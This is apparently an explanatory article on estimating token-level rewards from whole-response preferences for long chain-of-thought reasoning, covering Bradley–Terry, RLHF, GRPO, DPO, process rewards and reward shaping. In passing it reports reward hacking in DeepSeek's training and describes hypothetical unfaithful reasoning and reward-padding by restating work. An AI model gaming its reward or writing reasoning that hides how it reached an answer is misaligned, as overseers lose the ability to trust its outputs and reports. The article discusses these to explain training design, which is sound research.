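# Estimating token-level rewards from pairwise preferences for long chain-of-thought reasoning

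## Preferences, tokens and the reasoning chain

Token-level reward estimation means working out how much each token in a language model's output helped or harmed the result, when the feedback concerns only the output as a whole. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model writes one at a time. Models built for difficult questions write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and this reasoning may run to many thousands of tokens. A person who compares two such outputs normally reports only which is better. Researchers want to use many of these comparisons to estimate a numerical reward for every token, then use the rewards to train the model or to guide it while it writes.

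The running example is a problem about a shop that takes 25% off a 40-dollar shirt and then charges 10% tax on the reduced price. Two chains of thought work out what the customer pays, and both begin "a quarter of 40 is 10, the shirt now costs 30, and the tax is". One continues with 3 and correctly answers 33. The other continues with 4, the tax on the original price, and answers 34. Comparing the chains shows that the error comes from a single token, but the preference for the chain ending in 33 doesn't identify that token.

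### Labels and the Bradley–Terry model

That judgement is a preference label, which marks one of two complete responses to the same prompt as better. An outcome label marks a single complete response as right or wrong, usually based on its final answer. The shirt problem allows either kind, since one can prefer the first chain to the second or mark them 1 and 0. Many tasks allow only preferences. A letter of condolence, for example, has no answer key, and knowing that one draft is better than another does not establish that either is good.

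The difference between preference labels and outcome labels matters when interpreting the evidence, because much of the recent progress in reasoning came from outcome labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards from fixed rules, such as comparing the answer in a box with the known solution. Its developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen reward hacking, where training produces outputs that score well without being good. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) says that extending such training to tasks with only pairwise preferences is still challenging. Success on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about what preference labels can do.

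Learning from preferences requires some assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

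Suppose the chain that answers 33 scores 1.5 and the chain that answers 34 scores −0.5. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a judge will prefer the correct chain about 88% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings is used to estimate how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

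### From clips of behaviour to whole answers

Researchers estimated rewards for single moments from comparisons of longer stretches before the method was applied to text. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to a programmed reward. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which behaviour was better. They then trained a neural network to assign a reward to every moment, applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the two clips' total rewards. Although the contractors never scored individual moments, the network learned those scores because one reward function had to account for hundreds or thousands of comparisons together.

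The method worked with surprisingly little feedback. People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Two details of the method matter for later work. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the gap in quality is so large that the plain formula predicts almost none. They also chose to show judges short clips, and collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used entire runs of behaviour, for less than ten times the human effort.

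Language-model researchers went back to comparing entire runs. According to *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models, Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for following instructions. The judge compares two finished responses to the same prompt. This makes them easier to compare fairly than the robot clips, which usually started from different situations, but one label now has to cover a whole response, however long.

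### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Estimating a token's contribution requires treating each token as a separate choice. Rafailov and colleagues do this by modeling text generation as a decision process. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic, since the new state is the old prefix with that token appended. All the randomness comes from the model's selection of tokens, and the process stops when the model writes an end-of-text token.

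A token-level reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ is a number for token $a_t$ in the context of prefix $s_t$. Summing these numbers over each response gives the token version of the Bradley–Terry model, the same construction that Christiano and colleagues had used for clips:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^A_t,a^A_t) - \sum_t r(s^B_t,a^B_t)\Big).$$

The formula permits a reward at every token, but the standard training pipeline learns one score for the complete response and assigns it to the last token. Earlier tokens receive only a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the fixed starting model against which training measures change. Rafailov and colleagues call this a contradiction because optimization runs token by token. *TokenRatio* (2026) instead assumes a Bradley–Terry comparison at every position, so the single label applies to each pair of prefixes ending there. In the shirt problem,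 these comparisons cannot distinguish the two responses until the 3 and the 4 appear.

Paying the reward at the end does not prevent anyone from asking how things stand halfway through. The expected final reward of a prefix, also called its value, is the average score of the finished response if a stated model writes the rest. That model is the continuation policy, $\mu$ in the formulas below. The advantage of a token is the change in expected final reward that it brings about:

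$$V^{\mu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R \mid s\big], \qquad A^{\mu}(s,a) = V^{\mu}(s \text{ followed by } a) - V^{\mu}(s),$$

where $R$ is the score of the complete response. Textbooks write the first term of the advantage as $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$. The two agree here because adding a token is deterministic and no reward arrives along the way. When $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value is simply the chance of success.

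Assume, for the shirt, the following chances of ending with the right answer:

| Text so far | Chance of success | Advantage of the last token |
|---|---|---|
| "… the shirt now costs 30, and the tax is" | 0.80 | |
| "… and the tax is 3" | 0.98 | +0.18 |
| "… and the tax is 4" | 0.10 | −0.70 |

The last chance is 0.10 rather than zero because the continuation sometimes corrects the error. If the continuation policy only ever writes 3 or 4 at the fork, it must write 3 about 79.5% of the time for the weighted average of 0.98 and 0.10 to be 0.80. The two advantages cancel when weighted by the same frequencies, so an advantage compares a token with what the policy would have done on average. The values of the correct and wrong chains reach 1 and 0 by the end, so the remaining tokens of the correct chain share a further +0.02, and those of the wrong chain share −0.10.

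A different continuation policy would produce different numbers. One that repaired every slip would make the 4 look nearly harmless.

Value and advantage are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make a search keep the wrong steps. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), which uses outcome labels and scores whole steps instead of tokens, gives an example with two partial solutions. A step added to the more promising one lowers its chance of success by 0.05, while a step added to the other raises its chance by 0.20. A search that keeps the results with the highest value can retain the harmful step and discard the helpful one, because earlier steps had already put the first solution in a better position.

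### How the scores reach the model

Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward model to comparisons between outputs, then trains a policy, here the language model, to produce outputs with high predicted reward. The usual version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the model on good demonstrations, then collect the comparisons. During the final training, they subtract a penalty from the predicted reward for drift from the reference model.

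That final stage has often used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each prefix. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the safeguard that made PPO popular. The objective clips the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so that pushing the ratio far from 1 doesn't improve the objective.

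Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic, which *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes is typically as large as the policy. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Suppose three of four answers to the shirt problem are right and one is wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of the wrong chain gets roughly −1.73, including the tokens that worked out the discount correctly. Because GRPO relies entirely on comparing responses within the group, practitioners often draw many more samples per prompt than PPO needs, according to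 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop with a single classification loss on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this loss can pursue the same objective. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, with both measured against the reference model. The log-ratio reward it adjusts is a sum with one term per token.

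When a method keeps a separate reward model, its designer has to choose what that model scores. An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete response, while a process reward model scores each step of the chain, often a single line. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a checker exists but don't show which step was responsible for the result, while process rewards are denser, harder to collect and easier to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. Neither term specifies the training labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews some process reward models that learned from right-or-wrong marks on steps and others that learned from preferences between two steps or two partial chains.

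### Three meanings of "on track"

People hope that finer rewards will keep a long chain "on track", which can mean at least three things. One is soundness, meaning that each step is correct. Unsound chains reach the right answer more often than one might expect. A model asked to increase 30 by 10% could write that 10% of 30 is 4, then add 30 and 4 to get 33, and receive full marks because the two errors cancel.

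In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often correct answers to school mathematics problems rest on faulty reasoning. They asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a false statement or a step that someone would have to undo to reach the right answer. One model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, and an outcome reward model picked among its samples at test time. It got 16.6% of problems wrong, and 12.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions, also with an outcome reward model picking among its samples, got 14.8% wrong, and only 4.4% of its solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step. The annotators disagreed considerably, so these estimates of faulty reasoning are uncertain.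 The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both annotators had to find the error and 22.8% if only one had to.

A chain can also fail to complete its task even when every step is correct. It might correctly work out what the customer saved, the price under a 30% discount and the tax on two shirts, but never state what this customer pays. Checking each step individually will not detect this failure. Step correctness can even conflict with progress on the task. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find a solution, so a reward for correctness alone could discourage useful exploration.

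A chain can also be judged on honesty, meaning whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose the prompt contains a note with the figure 33, and the model takes its answer from the note and writes out a calculation afterwards. Each step is sound and the chain answers the question. A reward model that reads only the text would have to give this chain the same score as an identical one in which the calculation produced the answer. The format reward used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero made the model put its reasoning in a marked section, which makes the reasoning easier to inspect but does not test whether it produced the answer.

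## Why one label at the end teaches little about a long chain

A label on a finished response applies to every step, including irrelevant steps and those the model wrote after it had its answer. Credit assignment means working out which parts of the response caused its success or failure. This gets harder as chains grow, and chains have become much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, puts a typical answer to a school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and an answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000.

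### How much a label can carry

A choice between two responses has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, but scoring every token in two 10,000-token chains requires 20,000 scores. The label carries a full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. When the Bradley–Terry model already gives one chain an 88% chance of winning, as in the shirt example, the label carries about 0.53 bits on average.

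Finding a single wrong token among 10,000 equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, so it needs at least 14 yes-or-no answers, even if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Comparisons of whole chains narrow down the candidates far less efficiently.

This count overstates the problem, because a reward model is a single function fitted to all the labels together, not 20,000 separate numbers fitted to one comparison. The number of labels needed to fit that function depends on how much the chains have in common, and the same kinds of mistake turn up in many chains.

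### Sharing one reward among all the tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but that credit is right on average. In the shirt example, the model succeeds 80% of the time. Subtracting that average from the reward gives each token of a correct chain +0.20 and each token of a wrong chain −0.80 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). Chains that write 4 for the tax fail nine times in ten, so the 4 receives −0.70 on average, which equals its advantage. The 3 receives +0.18 on average, which also equals its advantage.

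Within a single chain, every token gets the same value. If the model writes 4, then notices the mistake and corrects it, the 4 gets the same +0.20 as the correction. Wording that doesn't affect the answer, such as "the price is now 30" instead of "the shirt now costs 30", gets +0.20 in most chains and −0.80 in the rest. These values average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.40, so training makes the wording more or less likely at random until enough samples cancel out.

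The noise grows with the number of choices that affect the result. Suppose a chain has $n$ independent choices, each equally likely to add 1 to the final score or subtract 1. One can estimate the effect of a choice from final scores by comparing the average score of chains where it went well with the average where it went badly. The true difference is 2, but the other choices add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n-1}$ to each chain's score. It takes $4(n-1)$ chains for the difference to be twice its standard error, or about 400 chains for 100 choices and 40,000 for 10,000. The same chains can be used to estimate the effects of all the choices, but if each choice were labeled, a single chain would be enough to learn every effect.

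Zhang derives the same kind of growth for reinforcement learning, where the variance of the training signal rises in proportion to the number of actions that share the reward. With 100 actions and a right-or-wrong reward, the survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse. That figure fits the calculation here if the ratio compares variances, since a ratio of standard deviations would be only 10 times worse.

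### Errors accumulate unless the model repairs them

Longer chains also have more steps that can go wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake, then all the steps in a 100-step chain are right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. For 1,000 steps, the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000. Under these assumptions, most long reasoning would fail.

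The calculation leaves out repair. Let a chain that is on track go off track with probability $e$ at each step, and let a chain that is off track return with probability $r$. After enough steps, the share of time it spends off track settles at

$$p_{\text{off}} = \frac{e}{e+r} = \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.2} \approx 4.8\%.$$

A chain that starts on track has a 4.3% chance of being off track after ten steps, and that chance barely changes afterwards, whether the chain runs for 100 steps or 10,000. The long-run chance depends only on the ratio of the error rate $e$ to the repair rate $r$. Halving the error rate or doubling the repair rate lowers it to 2.4%, so a training signal that teaches a model to notice its mistakes can be as useful as one that teaches it to avoid them.

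Length still matters if some errors are permanent. A model might misread the question at the start and never look at it again. If one error in ten is permanent, the rate of permanent errors is 0.001 per step. The chance of avoiding them all is then 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. It still falls exponentially with length, but at a tenth of the rate it would if every error were permanent.

When only the final answer is labeled, a chain that makes a mistake and then recovers gets full credit. The first studies of step labels used rules that did not give such a chain full credit.

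### Step labels against final-answer labels

Uesato and colleagues' figures on faulty reasoning come from a wider comparison of the two kinds of label at DeepMind, which used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The outcome-supervised model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer, while the step-supervised model learned to imitate human-written solutions. When the researchers took the most common answer among 96 samples, the outcome-supervised model got 23.5% of problems wrong and the step-supervised model 22.3%. The gap in reasoning was much larger, with a faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-supervised model's correct solutions and 11.4% of the step-supervised model's. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. One model wrongly stated that there are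 two days in a day but still reached the right answer, 12.

Uesato and colleagues then trained two reward models to pick among the samples. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. The two performed almost equally well. When the process reward model chose among the imitating model's samples, 14.1% of final answers were wrong, and 3.5% of the right answers had faulty reasoning. With the outcome reward model, these rates were 14.8% and 4.4%.

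Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's step-by-step predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer and checking it. Training the language model with the outcome reward model's scores, instead of checking answers directly, reduced the share of right answers that had faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. So a network can learn a good deal about steps from final-answer labels when many problems share the same kinds of step. The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

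About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The OpenAI team used a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder problems from the MATH dataset. Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. To learn more from each label, the researchers mostly showed labelers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. When the resulting process reward model picked among sampled solutions, its choices were correct on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On questions from science and mathematics exams released after the model's training data was collected, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

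The step labels stopped at the first incorrect step, so they added information to an outcome label only when the solution was wrong, by showing where the first error was. Solutions averaged about 11 steps, which gives 12 possibilities, since the first error could be at any of the 11 steps or there could be no error. Step labels could therefore provide up to 3.6 bits per solution, compared with at most one bit from an outcome label.

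These headline results aren't a controlled comparison, because the outcome reward model was trained on different solutions and roughly ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled one with much smaller models. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions. The first series was trained on the large model's labels for each step, the second on its label for the whole solution, and the third on a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and whole-solution labels gave better results than answer checks.

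The design separates two weaknesses of final-answer labels. First, checking only the answer marks bad reasoning as correct when it happens to end well, which explains why students learned more from the large model's verdict. Second, even that verdict doesn't show where the error is. The remaining gap between students trained on the verdict and students trained on step labels estimates how much knowing the location helps. This estimate may be too high, because the large model had itself learned from step labels and could favour students trained the same way.

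Both studies concern short solutions, and their methods make little allowance for a chain that repairs its own mistake. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, the same formula as the no-repair calculation. A flawless chain of 100 steps would score 0.37 if the reward model were 99% sure of each step, and a chain that made a mistake and fixed it would keep the low factor for the mistake. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, every step after the first major mistake counts as incorrect, including the step that corrects it. Neither study used preference labels. Lightman and colleagues also did not use their scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is about choosing between finished chains.

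### When final-answer labels are enough in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that learning from outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the length of the chain, than learning from step rewards. Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards along a chain add up to its known total, then treats the fitted rewards as if they were observed.

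If the fitted reward were 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on another, the errors would cancel and the total would still be right. The proof addresses this problem by using chains that pass through the same state. Suppose openings A and B both lead to one state, from which a chain can finish with C or D. If the fitted totals are right for A–C, A–D and B–C, subtraction shows that the total for B–D must also be right, even though nobody labelled it.

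The argument works only if the data cover the states that matter. Write $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for the policy that generated the labelled chains, $\pi$ for the policy one wants to evaluate, and $d(s,a)$ for the probability of visiting state $s$ and taking action $a$ there. The condition is that

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}$$

stays small, meaning that the new policy doesn't make any choice vastly more often than the old one did. With $N$ labelled chains of $H$ steps, the error in the new policy's estimated total reward is then, with high probability, at most proportional to

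$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log |\mathcal{R}|}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. Holding this bound constant requires data in proportion to $C$ and to $H^3$. Going from 10 steps to 1,000 would multiply the requirement by a million, though it is an upper bound and Jia and colleagues leave open whether the powers of $H$ can come down.

Long chains of thought do not meet the condition when treated as raw text. The state is the whole prefix, so two chains that open differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that when tokens are the actions, covering the states amounts to covering entire responses. If a new policy makes each token of some chain 1% more probable than the old one did, $C$ is at least $1.01^{1{,}000} \approx 21{,}000$ for a chain of 1,000 tokens and about $10^{43}$ for one of 10,000. Pan,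 Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length. A reward model must therefore score prefixes that were not in its training data, and these differ more from that data as the policy changes.

The standard guarantees for step labels contain the same coefficient, so this is not an argument for step labels. When $C$ is huge, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for either kind of label. Its conclusion could still roughly hold if a network learns that many prefixes are equivalent, for example that "the shirt now costs 30" leaves the same work to do however the chain got there. The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues behaved as though it had learned something like this on school mathematics. Whether networks do so over tens of thousands of tokens is an empirical question.

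The result extends to preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the error bound gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$ if total rewards range from 0 to $V$. Raising $V$ from 2 to 5 makes the bound about 1,000 times larger, and bringing it back down would take about a million times as many comparisons. Jia and colleagues regard the exponential dependence as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better, judges nearly always choose it, so the labels contain little information about how much better it is. Under the model, judges prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6.

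Jia and colleagues also ask which step rewards are safe to use when a developer can restart the model from intermediate points and check the results. They prove that maximizing the advantage under any continuation policy leads to the same best policy as maximizing the original reward. The advantages along a chain add up to its final reward minus the chance of success at the start, and that starting chance is the same for every chain. In the shirt example, they sum to +0.20 for the correct chain and −0.80 for the wrong one. Using the expected final reward itself as the step reward can lead to a worse policy. For example, a chain that pauses at a 98% chance of success to restate its work ten times would collect 9.8 extra points without improving that chance.

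### What DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the strongest practical evidence for final-answer labels. With no reward for individual steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Its chains also grew longer, and the model reconsidered earlier steps more often. This fits the repair calculation, since a final-answer reward reinforces successful recovery without anyone having to label it.

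The large number of labels helps to explain the success. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question, which comes to about 5.3 million graded answers. Each grade gives only one bit of information about a whole chain, but a program can easily grade millions of answers by comparing them with a key. The developers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they are hard to check.

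The developers avoided neural reward models, for both outcomes and steps, because of reward hacking and because repeatedly retraining the models takes computation and complicates training. These are reasons not to rely on a learned judge to find the faulty step, but knowing that step could still be useful. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that a process reward model brings back, at the level of steps, the vulnerability to gaming that automatic checks had removed from final answers.

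The developers also objected to PPO's critic, which has to predict the final reward from a prefix. This is hard when the only reward comes at the end, and they argue that it gets harder in long chains because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Their comparison on MATH problems, with a smaller model, is consistent with this. PPO's setting $\lambda$ controls how much it relies on the critic rather than the actual result. At the common value of 0.95, an error in the critic's prediction at the end of the chain has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$ in the credit of a token 100 places earlier, and PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At $\lambda = 1$, where the final result counts in full for every token, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

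DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, also learned from preferences, but only to a limited extent. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, judged by another language model, from questions that did not involve reasoning. The reward model scored only the final summary, not the chain of thought. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The run therefore offers almost no evidence that preferences can teach a model to reason.

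### Where the debate stands in 2026

Zhang surveys 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026 and judges that one shared reward works reasonably well for a single chain of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, because only a few tokens are critical decisions. The case for finer credit is stronger for agents, which are models that act over many turns by calling tools and reading the results. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With one reward per attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it. Zhang cites experiments in which PPO with a single final reward failed to learn tasks of many turns, while a method that assigned credit to each turn separately succeeded. Of the 56 papers that Zhang counts as core methods, 31 deal wholly or partly with agents and 21 with single reasoning chains.

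Token count is a rough guide to when shared credit stops being reasonable. According to Zhang's survey, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025 problems. That is more than double the upper limit of the range in which the survey calls shared credit reasonable, yet final-answer rewards trained the model successfully. The number of consequential choices probably matters more than the number of tokens, but nobody can count those choices just by reading a transcript.

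Finer credit also requires a training signal for individual steps. Zhang examined 42 methods in full and found that 32 were designed to handle intermediate steps whose correctness no one can check directly. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels still come mostly from human annotators or from sampling continuations and checking their outcomes. Sampling works only if those outcomes can be graded. For a task with no answer key, such as the letter of condolence, the grades have to come from human judgements, usually comparisons between whole responses, or from a model trained on them.

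## What a comparison of two answers determines about each token

Suppose judges compare the two shirt solutions repeatedly and, in 88% of comparisons, choose the one that answers 33. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that solution's total score must be 2 higher than the other's. The judges' choices don't show which tokens account for the difference. The table gives three possibilities, listing the reward in the correct chain first and in the wrong chain second.

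| Where the reward goes | Shared opening | 3 or 4 | 33 or 34 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the tax | 0 and 0 | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | +1 and −1 |
| On the final answer | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| Across the whole chain | +7 and +7 | +3 and −1 | −2 and 0 | +8 and +6 |

Every row predicts the same 88%. The last row gives 7 points to the shared opening, which cancel because both chains contain it. It also penalises the correct answer, 33, but not the wrong one.

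Comparisons with other chains don't determine each token's reward. Suppose a third chain includes the 4 but then corrects the mistake and answers 33. Comparing it with the first two determines its total score but not the reward for the 4. Raising that reward by 1 and lowering the reward of every token that could come next by 1 leaves every chain's total unchanged. The same adjustment is possible at any token before the last.

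### Moving reward between tokens

All such adjustments have one form, called potential-based shaping. Let $F$ be any function that assigns a number to each prefix, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + F(s \text{ followed by } a) - F(s).$$

Adding up the new rewards over a complete response adds and subtracts each intermediate value of $F$ once, so the only $F$ terms left are $F(\text{finished response}) - F(\text{prompt})$. If $F$ is zero for every finished response, the total reward of every response to a prompt changes by the same amount, and no predicted preference changes. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards related in this way as equivalent.

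The converse also holds, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ predict the same preference between every two complete responses to a prompt. Each response's total under $r'$ must then exceed its total under $r$ by the same constant $c$. For any prefix, let $F$ be the running difference between the two rewards, minus that constant:

$$F(s_t) = \sum_{i<t}\big[r'(s_i,a_i) - r(s_i,a_i)\big] - c.$$

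Adding a token changes $F$ by exactly $r' - r$, which is the shaping equation. At a finished response the running difference equals $c$, so $F$ is zero, as required. The definition works because only one sequence of tokens leads to each prefix. In a maze, by contrast, two routes to the same square might have different running differences.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a corresponding result for decision processes in general. Even unlimited comparisons of complete runs cannot distinguish a reward from shaped versions of it. Observing the exact total reward of every run determines the constant $c$ but does not resolve the ambiguity from shaping. Outcome labels therefore determine the division of reward among tokens no better than preference labels do. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*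 (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that because many allocations fit the same outcome labels, reward models trained on them may give credit to formatting that happens to accompany success.

In principle, comparing fragments would remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons of arbitrary fragments determine the reward of every possible step, but their proof allows comparisons between a single step and nothing. It's hard to see how a person could judge whether writing "3" is better than writing nothing. Christiano and colleagues also used fragments, in the form of video clips, but if both clips have the same length, a constant added to the reward at every moment still cancels in the comparison.

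The estimated margin also depends on how we assume judges make mistakes. If judges never erred, their choices would show only which chain scores higher, so margins of 2 and 200 would look the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer the margin from how often judges pick the worse chain. If judges instead answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and follow the model otherwise, the same 88% preference for one chain implies a margin of about 2.5 instead of 2.

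### When the division matters

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the decision process, adding any other reward that depends on the transition can make a worse policy look best. Adding the expected final reward at every step is not potential-based shaping, so a chain could increase its total reward by restating its work.

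For text, the first half of the theorem follows from the sums above. Shaping changes the total reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, so it changes every policy's average total by that amount and doesn't affect how the policies rank.

Shaping can still change the course of training. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the learner has to correct if it is poorly chosen.

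Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. This is true for finding the best policy, but not for several common uses of token rewards.

A comparison of two answers doesn't determine token rewards well enough to check steps, because the token a checker flags depends on how the reward is allocated. A checker that looks for the lowest-scoring token would flag the 4 if the reward is on the tax, and the 34 if it is on the final answer. Under the last allocation in the table, it would flag the 33 in the correct chain.

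PPO's clipped updates can also depend on how the reward is allocated among tokens. The clip commonly takes effect once a token's probability has risen by 20%. When training uses each token's own reward as its advantage, a round of updates can raise the probability of the chain by only about 20% if one token holds all the reward, but by a factor of up to $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ if the same reward is spread over 20 tokens.

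Methods that look only a short way ahead have a similar problem. If the reward is on the final answer, a search that compares partial chains just after the tax figure gives 3 and 4 the same score. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, has a similar but milder effect. With a discount of 1% per token, a 2-point margin on an answer 100 tokens later counts for only 0.73 toward the tax figure's credit.

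### What comparisons do determine

Under the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the score of every complete response up to one constant per prompt. Once a continuation policy is chosen, the value of a prefix is its expected final reward, which is the average score of its completions under that policy. The unknown constant therefore shifts every value for a prompt equally and cancels in the advantages, which are differences between values, so the comparisons determine every advantage exactly.

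In the shirt example, if every correct response scores 1.5 and every wrong one scores −0.5, the chances of success assumed earlier give a value of 1.10 before the tax figure, 1.46 after a 3 and −0.30 after a 4. The advantage is therefore +0.36 for the 3 and −1.40 for the 4. Adding 10 to both scores would raise all three values by 10 and leave both advantages unchanged.

The preference labels don't determine which continuation policy to use. If we choose a policy that writes 3 just as often but recovers from a 4 nine times in ten, the same scores give the 4 an advantage of about −0.13 instead of −1.40. Gao and colleagues point out that the continuation policy also changes during training, which can change the value of a given prefix, so they retrain their reward model on recent samples.

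This is consistent with the result of Jia and colleagues that final labels can be enough. Their guarantee concerns the total reward of a new policy, which every allocation in the table estimates equally well.

### How methods choose an allocation

Any method that produces token scores from whole-response labels must add an assumption about where the reward goes. The main choices are:

- The standard RLHF reward model gives the whole score to the last token.
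- Methods based on advantages choose a continuation policy and give each token the change in expected final reward. This is the last-token reward after shaping, with $F$ equal to the value of each unfinished prefix.
- DPO uses the log-ratio reward, which at the optimum is the advantage under the best policy for an objective that penalises drift from the reference model.
- *TokenRatio* applies the label at every position.
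- A network that fits summed token rewards, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips, leaves the choice to its architecture and training. Such a network will tend to score similar passages alike, which may or may not pick out errors.

Equal credit, as in GRPO, isn't a reward for a token in its context, because the same opening gets different credit depending on how the chain turns out. A single function of the prefix and the token would give that opening the same credit every time.

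Comparing responses that share a long beginning can reduce the need for assumptions about how reward is divided among tokens. The rewards for the shared tokens cancel, so the difference in total reward must come from the later tokens. The comparison still doesn't determine how much each later token contributes.

### Labels that a model can predict from the first half

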